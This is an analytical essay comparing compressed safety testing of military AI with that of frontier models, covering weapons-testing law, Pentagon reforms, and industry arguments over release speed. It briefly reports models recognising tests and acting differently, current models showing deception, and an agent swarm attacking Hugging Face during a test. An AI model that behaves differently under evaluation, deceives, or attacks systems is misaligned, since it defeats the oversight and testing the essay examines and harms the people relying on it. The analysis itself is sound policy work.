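# Rushed testing of military AI and of frontier AI models: how far the two cases match, and which checks carry over

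## How weapons and frontier models are tested before release

In January 2026 the Pentagon told its commanders that moving too slowly on AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend (US Department of War, 2026). Nine months earlier, Semafor relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its safety testers from months to days (*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025).

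Armed forces and the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) must both decide how much to find out about a system before people depend on it. Armed forces have long experience of this, and the US Congress set part of the requirement in law in 1989. The companies have only a few years' experience and largely set their own rules. Testing in both cases starts with the maker's own checks and moves towards conditions closer to real use.

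### A weapon's path to full-rate production

A new American weapon first goes through developmental testing, in which the contractor and the programme office, the military team that manages the purchase, check whether it meets its specification. Engineers test components, then subsystems, then the hardware and software together. Operational testing follows, in which ordinary users try to do their job with the system and testers judge whether they can. Federal law, as republished by the website PolicyRisk, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is fit for typical military users. With a new radar, developmental testers would check that it detects a target at the range in the contract. Operational testers would give it to a regular crew in bad weather, with someone jamming the signal, and see whether the crew finds the aircraft in time.

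The Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing separate, as the National Academies described in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both is ready for fielding, which means delivery to the units that will use it, though it may not reach full capability until years later.

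Production starts before testing ends, with a small first run called low-rate initial production. The main decision is whether to go on to full-rate production. Section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars a major weapon programme from going beyond the first run until it has completed its initial operational test. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees such tests independently of the programmes it judges, must then report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress must have that report before the department makes its final decision. Simulation, computer modelling and document reviews cannot by themselves count as the test. The contractor's employees may not help run it, except in support jobs they would also do in combat.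 A companion section sets the same limit on missiles and major munitions until realistic lethality tests are complete.

Section 4171 does not stop the department from buying a weapon in quantity after the test office has called it unsuitable, though Congress will have the test office's report by then. Nor does it forbid putting a weapon into operation before the full-rate decision, but the test office must report as soon as practicable after the department decides to do so. The law therefore restrains mass production much more firmly than first use, and a unit can go to war with equipment whose operational testing is unfinished.

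### Faster pathways, and the authority to operate

Much military AI is software, which has no production line to hold back. The Pentagon buys software and urgently needed equipment through separate acquisition pathways, each with its own rules. A 2020 instruction set test procedures for five pathways, according to Inside Defense's *dod instruction test and evaluation*: urgent needs, a middle tier for prototypes and quick fielding, major weapons, software, and business systems. On the urgent pathway, the official in charge may ask for an abbreviated test plan, according to *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers. The programme does not normally need a full test master plan, but some assessment of performance is still required before deployment.

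Congress went further in December 2025. Section 218 of that year's defence act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, exempts some programmes from the initial operational test, so no single test has to finish before those systems are released. The exemption covers software programmes, with their associated hardware, that began on or after December 18, 2025, and any others that the Secretary designates once guidance is out. Each exempt programme instead needs a single strategy that combines developmental and operational testing and collects data throughout, including from systems already in the field. The test office remains independent. It has unrestricted access to the raw data and evaluates it continuously, but it may not require a particular test plan or insist on approving tests in advance.

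There is a technical reason for this besides impatience. The National Academies considered it certain that AI models in service will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave unexpectedly. Developers then have to retrain the model and test it again, possibly many times, which is hard to do in a process built around a single handover from developmental to operational testing. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the test office itself, DOT&E, endorsed a move to integrated testing and to using data from a system's whole life.

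Software that runs on a government network must also have an authority to operate, which is a security approval. An official reviews how well the software resists intrusion, accepts whatever risk remains and allows it to run. The House Armed Services Committee, in *Innovation and Technology*, called the approval process a key enabler of rapid software development, and the Department of War put it, along with testing and certification, on a list of "blockers" to eliminate. The approval does not replace an operational test, because a program that picks out targets in drone footage could be secure against hackers and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

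For AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from what was then called the Department of Defense, directs operational testers to evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its human operators. They must also keep a set of test data that does not overlap with the training data and that the developers never see. However, because procedures for testing generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were not yet mature, the manual as issued does not apply to either, which excludes every frontier chatbot.

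### A frontier model's path to a system card

The order of tests varies because each AI company sets its own, but testing usually starts during training. Developers periodically save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and run benchmarks on them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and tasks with a scoring method. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, written for military testers, O'Brien (2025) compared this use of benchmarks to developmental testing. Benchmarks allow fair comparisons between models, but O'Brien says that reasoning benchmarks often fail to predict how a finished system will do on its users' real tasks. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so an early checkpoint may behave quite differently from the finished product.

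Dangerous-capability evaluations come next. They test whether the model could carry out, or seriously help someone carry out, a severely harmful act such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute runs these tests. In the simplest version, another AI model grades the answers to expert-written questions, after the institute has calibrated the grader against human experts. In a harder version, the evaluators give the model software tools and ask it to find a "flag", a piece of data hidden in a target computer, to see whether it can combine the steps of an intrusion. The most expensive version is an uplift study, which measures what the model adds by comparing people who attempt a task with its help to people who have only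 an internet search.

A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to draw it out. Evaluators therefore reword prompts, train the model further on the task, connect it to tools and try to get round its refusals, all of which takes time and skill. The institute admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined user might.

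Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, overlaps with this work but relies more on the tester's ingenuity. Experts at the institute either probe a defined scenario step by step, such as committing a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. This testing is deeper than automated testing but less broad. The institute's red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

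The company's own staff do much of this testing. Third-party evaluators, which may be public or private, then repeat some of the tests or add their own, if the company gives them access. Their independence makes the results more credible, but the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe. The company compares the results with its safety framework, which sets out publicly which capabilities require which safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. It normally publishes a system card, its safety report on the model, around the time of launch. This covers some of the same topics as the Pentagon test office's report to Congress. The major difference is that the developer writes the system card.

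Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, comes early in this order. Once a checkpoint works well enough, staff can use it to write code or run experiments before evaluators have finished and before any system card exists. An outside evaluator who gets access a few weeks before launch may therefore start testing after staff have begun using the model. The AI Security Institute chose to test before external deployment, when customers get the model, because it expected risk to jump at that point. That timing makes sense for misuse by outsiders, but less so for a model that might do damage by its own actions on the company's network, because that risk begins with internal use.

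### What a clean test record supports

If a system fails on an unknown fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it does get through all *n*, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

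With 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, so testers can claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. That may be enough for a weapon that a crew fires twice a year, but a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could fail nearly 10,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test. Testers need 3,000 clean trials to claim a rate below 0.1%, and 30,000 to claim a rate below 0.01%. A single failure among the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

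Automated tests can reach such numbers quickly, which is the best reason not to equate short testing with bad testing. Slow methods cannot reach them. Few programmes can afford 300 live missile firings, and if an expert tries a red-team scenario once without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. The AI Security Institute sorted its work into three tiers by duration. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another one to two weeks on hand-made attacks and some expert red-teaming. Full red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, can take several weeks more. The institute presented these tiers as an ideal still in progress, and better tools may have shortened them since. On its figures, a tester with less than a week could run the automated tests but would have no time to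 follow up an alarming result.

All of this arithmetic assumes that test conditions resemble use. The trials have to be a fair sample of what the system will meet, and they have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. This is why the Department of Defense wants test data that represent real operations and include unfamiliar and faulty inputs. A test without failures in desert daylight puts no bound on the failure rate in a forest at night. Attackers also break the assumption, because they search for an input that works instead of drawing inputs at random. A failure that turns up once in 100,000 ordinary requests may turn up on every request from someone who has found the trick. Frontier models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently there, a problem called evaluation awareness that missiles do not have.

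### Four meanings of "compressed testing"

People use the phrase for four different cuts, and extra time repairs only some of them.

The plainest sign of rushed testing is a shorter testing period. *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, a City AM article, cites a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023, while newer models had days, sometimes less than a week, by 2025. A shorter period alone is weak evidence of rushing, since a company that has automated its tests may run in an afternoon what once took a month. Shorter schedules are likely to cut uplift studies, extended red-teaming and follow-up on odd results.

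Testers can also have enough time but too little access. If they see only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, they may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are hiding it. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to give operational testers the training data and technical specifications, whereas an outside evaluator of a frontier model gets only what the company agrees to share.

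In a third kind of compression, testers examine an earlier version of the model than the one the company releases. O'Brien warned that small changes to a system can noticeably alter its performance, and advised testers to repeat their experiments as it is updated. In the arithmetic above, 300 clean trials on a March checkpoint bound the failure rate of that checkpoint only. If the model has since had more training or new tools, *n* starts again from zero, unless someone can show that the changes do not matter.

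Finally, there may be fewer testers. Halving a red team removes as many hours of expert attention as halving its testing time, but a report on testing time would not show the cut. A directive of May 2025 reorganized and shrank the Pentagon's test office. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) described the reform as an attempt to gain agility and reduce bureaucratic friction. A smaller staff can still run every scheduled test but have less time to read the data from each.

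## The case for releasing sooner

Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, ordered the cuts to the Pentagon's test office and has since argued that slow fielding endangers troops. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, makes a similar argument about frontier models, but the danger he sees is losing ground to Chinese developers. Both believe that early use teaches more than long testing.

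### The side that learns fastest

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War starts from the claim that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He told commanders to "weaponize learning speed", which in practice means giving operators AI tools, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

A program that picks out enemy drones in camera footage may start to miss them when the enemy repaints them. A force that can retrain and update the program within a week has this problem for a week, while one that must finish a year-long test before each update has it for the whole year. If the enemy really does change that quickly, the long test leaves soldiers with a worse tool, however careful the testing is.

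Hegseth's second reason is the pace of commercial progress. He wrote that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a model that passes a long test is already out of date by the time it is deployed. He therefore wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

Hegseth listed testing as a "blocker" alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. He also changed what managers answer for. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. Seven lead projects had six months to give users a first demonstration. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Hegseth ordered no separate measure of reliability, though a tool that kept failing would presumably score badly on mission impact.

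He was blunter in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. According to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers, including test and evaluation, "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An operational risk is a danger to the mission, which a commander weighs against other dangers such as enemy fire. If testing counts as one, an official who wants to run a test has to justify the time it takes, whereas under the older view an official had to justify skipping it.

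Emil Michael, the Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering, said in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and promised to match the pace of the American AI industry. The Pentagon's pace therefore depends partly on companies that have their own reasons to hurry. If those companies shorten their tests, a department that adopts each new model within weeks has little time to make up for the missing testing.

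Some people who want faster adoption do not want less testing. Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, and Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official, argued that whichever of the American and Chinese militaries adopts AI more widely will win the race. But Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, called the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a false one. Their main example was a programme that helps command centres interpret large amounts of data. Operators worked directly with its developers and had a minimum usable version in 18 months. Six months later it was in use around the world. They blamed delays on budgets, administration and endless pilot projects. If they are right about the causes, cutting tests would save less time than Hegseth expects.

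### Fewer overseers, and an order from the president

Hegseth had acted on some of these views before he wrote the strategy. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work at the test office, including functions no statute required. He said this work affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. He cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week, which was expected to save more than $300 million a year. Before the cuts, the office had about 94 staff and 100 to 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025).

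The Pentagon added that the change would restore the office to its original role as an overseer and show more trust in the armed services, which have test organisations of their own. By this account, the office had come to repeat the services' testing.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who had to meet the office's demands, gave this view some support. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome", that its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back might make sense. He also described it as an honest broker in the eyes of Congress. Hegseth, however, named no weapon in his memo that the office had delayed and did not estimate how much time he expected to save. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had streamlined some processes but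 reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

In June 2026 President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered them to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave the Secretary of War and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to change how they buy models, so that their staff would have models at least as capable as those available to the public. He argued that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight.

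Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the order as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. That fairly describes its emphasis, but Trump also made testing compulsory. He gave officials the same 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI and asked for plans for an AI test range. His definition of a robust system includes performance outside the conditions it was designed for, which a quick test is likely to leave out. He did not say what an agency should do if it cannot finish such tests "without delay".

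### What the companies argue

The companies' oldest argument is that a laboratory cannot reproduce what millions of people will do with a model. OpenAI's answer, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a model in stages, watch how people use it, fix what goes wrong and then widen access. Defenders of this approach add that a series of modest releases gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust, which they would not have if a much stronger model came out after a long gap.

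For rare faults, the statistics support this argument. Suppose a model fails badly on one request in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the company then releases the model to a tenth of its customers, and they make 100,000 requests a day, the fault will appear about once a day. The company will learn of it within the week if somebody notices and reports it, but each failure will affect a customer.

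That may be acceptable when the failure is a wrong answer about train times, but not when it is serious help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out criteria for the dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. One criterion is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning immediate or impossible to undo. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level in such a capability must have adequate safeguards before external deployment. So the argument for iterative deployment, as OpenAI applies it, covers faults that someone can still repair.

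The second argument is that testing has become faster. OpenAI published that framework in April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report on its shortened testing. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated evaluations to keep up with the "faster cadence". An OpenAI spokesperson referred Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, to the framework when it asked about the report.

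Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded to the report by saying that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also answered the complaint that testers had examined unfinished checkpoints, saying that these were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no agreed standard required evaluators to train a model further before testing it, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

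The reply on automation is plausible. But OpenAI said in the same post that experts still carry out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things, and more frequent model improvements do not make experts work faster. The post also does not compare what the automated tests and the older, longer process would each catch on the same model. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether the shorter testing gave OpenAI as much assurance as the longer process would have.

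The third argument is about competition. People familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder. Put charitably, this is a safety argument, because if a careful company waits, its users go to a less careful one and the delay protects nobody. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But any company can believe it is the careful one, so the argument gives all of them a reason to hurry.

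Zuckerberg has applied the same reasoning to countries. In July 2026 the Trump administration was setting up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models, and Zuckerberg objected that 30 or 60 days was "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field (Quartz, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had recently released Kimi K3, which beat several American models on industry benchmarks. In an essay the next month, he wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership and let foreign models race ahead. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also quotes him as more worried about centralization than about any specific risk that others raise. He sees wide, early release as a safeguard in itself because it stops one government or company from holding too much power over the technology.

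Zuckerberg accepts that a lab may need to delay a release for safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development. Zuckerberg replied that each lab should move at whatever pace safety requires. He said Meta had held back its own Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also wanted more independent evaluators (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). Later that month he repeated to NBC News that each lab should take the time it needs and that the industry does not need to coordinate (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

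His two positions are compatible. If one American company waits, the others can still release, so the country keeps its lead even if that company falls behind. A rule that delays all of them could threaten that lead. But the Muse delay is also evidence against the claim that a company in this race has no time to wait, because Meta chose to wait for months.

Zuckerberg bases his confidence in voluntary delay on companies' incentives. He argued that nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions and that companies face liability for harm, so there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". These incentives work better for faults that customers notice and dislike than for harm to people who are not customers or harm that takes years to prove. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about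 its platforms' dangers to children, The Express Tribune noted. That liability was expensive, but it came long after Meta released the products.

### The same premises in two settings

Put as premises and a conclusion, the military and commercial arguments look like this:

| | Armed forces | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will not wait | Adversaries are already fielding AI | American and Chinese competitors keep releasing new models |
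| A lead is valuable | Faster and more accurate decisions win battles and protect troops | A lead brings users, revenue and influence, and supports national leadership |
| Faults found in use can be fixed in time | Operators report a fault and developers send an update | The company monitors use, then repairs, restricts or withdraws the model |
| Long tests add little | The enemy and the software change before the test ends | Automated evaluations do most of the work in days |
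| Conclusion | Field the system now and keep testing it in service | Release the model in stages and keep monitoring it |

A simple comparison shows what each premise contributes. Let *q* be the chance that further testing would catch a serious fault before release, and *H* the harm which that fault would otherwise do before anyone fixed it. Let *C* be the cost of each day without the system and *t* the number of extra days of testing. Leaving aside the time needed for repairs, more testing is worthwhile when

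*q* × *H* > *C* × *t*

A rival who will not wait and a valuable lead both make *C* larger. Quick repairs make *H* smaller, and *q* is small if long tests add little. Someone who accepts all four premises should release early. But if the fault in question would do its damage at once, quick repairs would not help, and *H* may be so large that the other three premises no longer matter.

*C* includes very different losses for a commander and a company. In a war, a day without a working tool may mean that a drone the tool would have detected kills soldiers. A company that delays a release by a day loses revenue and perhaps market position. Its customers lose something too, but most can still use its previous model or a competitor's.

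The harm *H* also falls on different people in the two cases. A commander's own troops are among the first to suffer from a faulty weapon, though civilians may suffer too. When a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the damage, while the company that released the model early keeps the revenue. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore underestimate *H*. The military argument is also weaker in peacetime, because a day without the tool reduces readiness for a possible war rather than losing lives that day.

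### The people harmed by waiting

The best argument for speed is that people also die when a system is withheld, and those deaths are hard to trace to the delay. If a targeting program mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, investigators will know who died and probably why. But when soldiers die in an ambush that a program still in testing would have revealed, the casualty report will list the ambush as the cause. Officials who answer only for deaths caused by released systems will tend to test for too long, even if they are conscientious.

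Suppose that a base loses two soldiers a month to drone attacks, and that a new AI warning system would prevent half of those deaths. If the commander delayed the system for three more months of testing, three soldiers would die who could have been saved. Suppose also that the testing has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people. The testing then saves two lives on average, fewer than the delay loses, so the commander should field the system now. If the chance is 20%, the testing saves four lives on average, and the commander should wait. The two options are equal at 15%, and hardly anyone can estimate such a chance to within five percentage points before testing.

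The estimate of three lives lost to waiting depends on the claim that the system prevents half of the deaths, and an operational test is supposed to establish whether that is true. If the system fails in rain, or gives so many false alarms that the crew turns it off, waiting would lose far fewer lives. When Plumb and Horowitz wrote that AI tools have the accuracy needed to save lives, they were referring to tools they described as validated. The case for releasing sooner to save lives is therefore strongest when early tests have already shown a clear benefit and the remaining tests concern rarer faults.

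Even then, a partial release is usually possible. The commander in the example could give the system to the one base under attack, keep the old sentries in place and continue the tests elsewhere. American law allows for this. Early use makes sense when the danger is immediate, because the soldiers who bear the risk of a faulty system are the same ones who would face the drones without it.

Companies can make the same argument when a model would do something that existing models cannot. Quartz reported that Zuckerberg wants policymakers to remove obstacles to new medicines developed with AI, and the death of a patient waiting for a treatment matters as much as the death of a soldier in an ambush. But a month's delay to a general-purpose model does not delay a medicine by a month if researchers can keep using the previous version, or if clinical trials take up most of the time. A company could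 also give the new model to a few research laboratories first and withhold it from everyone else until the tests are done.

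## The case for finishing the tests first

Hegseth and Zuckerberg fear that a rival will get ahead. Before today's frontier models existed, several military writers had argued that an armed force's own hurry is also a danger. In 2026, defence analysts, employees of AI companies and the head of Anthropic made similar arguments, though they disagree about how much delay careful testing has to cause.

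### Being ahead and being safe

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank CNAS, that superiority "is not synonymous with security". He looked back at nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, and concluded that a military that adopts complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies should expect accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage.

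All four properties also make tests less informative. A complex system can meet more combinations of conditions than anyone can test. If a system is opaque, testers can see that it passed but not why, so they cannot tell whether it would pass in other conditions. A novel system has no accident record to help testers decide what to test. An interactive system may behave differently when it meets an enemy's systems, which the testers do not have.

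Danzig understood why the American military wants superiority and did not ask it to stop competing, but he denied that having the better technology necessarily makes a force safer. He recommended careful design, planning for failures and international cooperation. He thought cooperation would be the hardest of these, and it matters because powerful technologies also reach forces with weaker safety standards. If he is right, finishing American tests would solve only part of the problem, because an accident with another country's system could still start a crisis.

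### How belief in a race shortens tests

Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, is often cited as a sceptic about the AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he used a standard political science definition, under which rivals are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year rather than the normal 4 to 5%. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, which was far too little to qualify.

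He nevertheless warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety. The two positions are consistent because a commander acts on what he believes about the enemy. Suppose that 100 days of testing would prevent accidents that would otherwise kill ten soldiers on average. If the enemy is far behind, waiting leads to perhaps 0.05 deaths a day, or five in all, and the commander should test. If he wrongly believes that the enemy is about to field a similar system, he may expect 0.15 deaths a day, or 15 in all, and skip the tests. The enemy then sees the new system arrive early, takes it as proof of a race and hurries too, which makes the commander's fear partly true. Both sides end up with less reliable systems, and neither gains a lead.

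Scharre called this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. He therefore advised governments to avoid claims of an arms race and to show rivals that they value reliable systems, for example by funding testing. Hegseth's talk of a race goes against this advice.

Scharre argued that a military programme can be slow overall and still rush a crucial step, as when the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight. He was answering the objection that armed forces are unlikely to rush anything because they are slow and cautious. He also thought that armed forces tolerate accidents more than outsiders suppose. From 2006 to 2020, accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members. With a new technology, nobody knows the accident rate in advance, so officials who think they are accepting a small risk may be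 accepting a large one.

The argument is weakest in its evidence that rivalry is to blame. Scharre's most detailed case is the V-22 aircraft, whose managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazard that later caused a fatal crash. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The case shows that schedule pressure can lead managers to cut tests. It is plausible that fear of a rival has the same effect, but the V-22 case is not evidence of that.

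### A waiver does not supply testers

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into statute. The board rests on the idea that less oversight means more speed. It also allows a programme to negotiate its way out of tests that every programme previously had to pass.

To waive a test sensibly, an official has to know what it would have found and whether something else covers the same risk. That takes more expertise than applying a fixed rule, and the Pentagon has been losing staff with that expertise to retirements, buyouts and job cuts. The strategy also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model, so the government takes on risks that a supplier's restrictions might have limited.

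Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accepted that many of the old barriers were worth removing. Jordan Kane is a former adviser to Congress and the Pentagon, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They object that the department "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". A waiver solves the problem if a programme is waiting six months for nine signatures on a form, but if the delay is because nobody is available to test the model, a waiver ends the wait and leaves the model untested.

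They found shortages in five areas:

- **Workforce:** the department has too few machine-learning engineers, and a new one may wait most of a year for a security clearance.
- **Computing:** the Pentagon's own facilities take six to 18 months to accredit, and classified ones can take more than two years.
- **Data:** contracts often leave the department without the right to train AI on data from its own operations.
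- **Evaluation:** it relies largely on benchmarks that the sellers provide.
- **Authority to operate:** a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

Kane and Chaudhry use Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and ranking targets, as their example for evaluation. In Army trials in 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In 2026 the military used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first day of Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran. Maven may have improved a great deal in those two years, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon has no independent way to check.

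They would loosen the security review for models that change every few months, making provisional approval the norm and monitoring the software afterwards, because a long review of a fixed version is out of date by the time it ends. But they would keep a separate, independent test of whether the model does what its seller claims, which they describe as the gate that "cannot be relaxed".

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that testing helps adoption, since operators bypass tools they do not trust. Operators probably do this when they can compare a tool's output with what they see for themselves. It is less certain that they would bypass a system that produces fluent, precise recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that people defer to such systems too readily, so operators may trust an untested model too much as easily as too little.

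### The companies' employees, and Amodei

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, because the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the pace of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*.

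The request partly resembles Kane and Chaudhry's. A government that decides in an emergency to slow AI development will need a way to check that every company has slowed down, and building one takes time.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. Two developments had persuaded him: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during a test in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

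He also tried to explain what the extra time is for, which people who call for delay often leave out. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show faults such as deception, so researchers can learn from them how to prevent worse ones. This is a better case for delay in 2026 than a general appeal to caution. But if researchers learn most from the newest models, slower progress also postpones some of that learning.

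Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), set out five principles for legislation. The principle closest to weapons testing is mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

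This power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei's gate would come earlier than the one in American weapons law, which mainly holds back full-rate production, because he is worried about what a model does before any customer sees it, including helping to build the next one. He therefore also suggested that developers should have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

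Amodei wants a law because voluntary restraint fails if one company abandons it. The competitive argument in the last section can also support such a law, because a company that says it cannot wait while others release has a reason to want a rule that makes all of them wait.

Amodei believes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices by example, and that it does this best when it is in the lead. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so spreading them doesn't justify a race for capability. Some politicians want much more than tests. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

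### Who gains from mandatory tests

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that their rivals will find hard to meet. As in other industries, a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If mandatory testing costs $20 million a model, a company that earns $20 billion a year would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing one model, while a company that earns $100 million would spend 20%.

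The timing adds to the suspicion, because Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, when cheaper Chinese models were catching up. Many of these are open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best of them were about four months behind the leading closed American models. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slower pace. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also thought the companies' safety fears were genuine.

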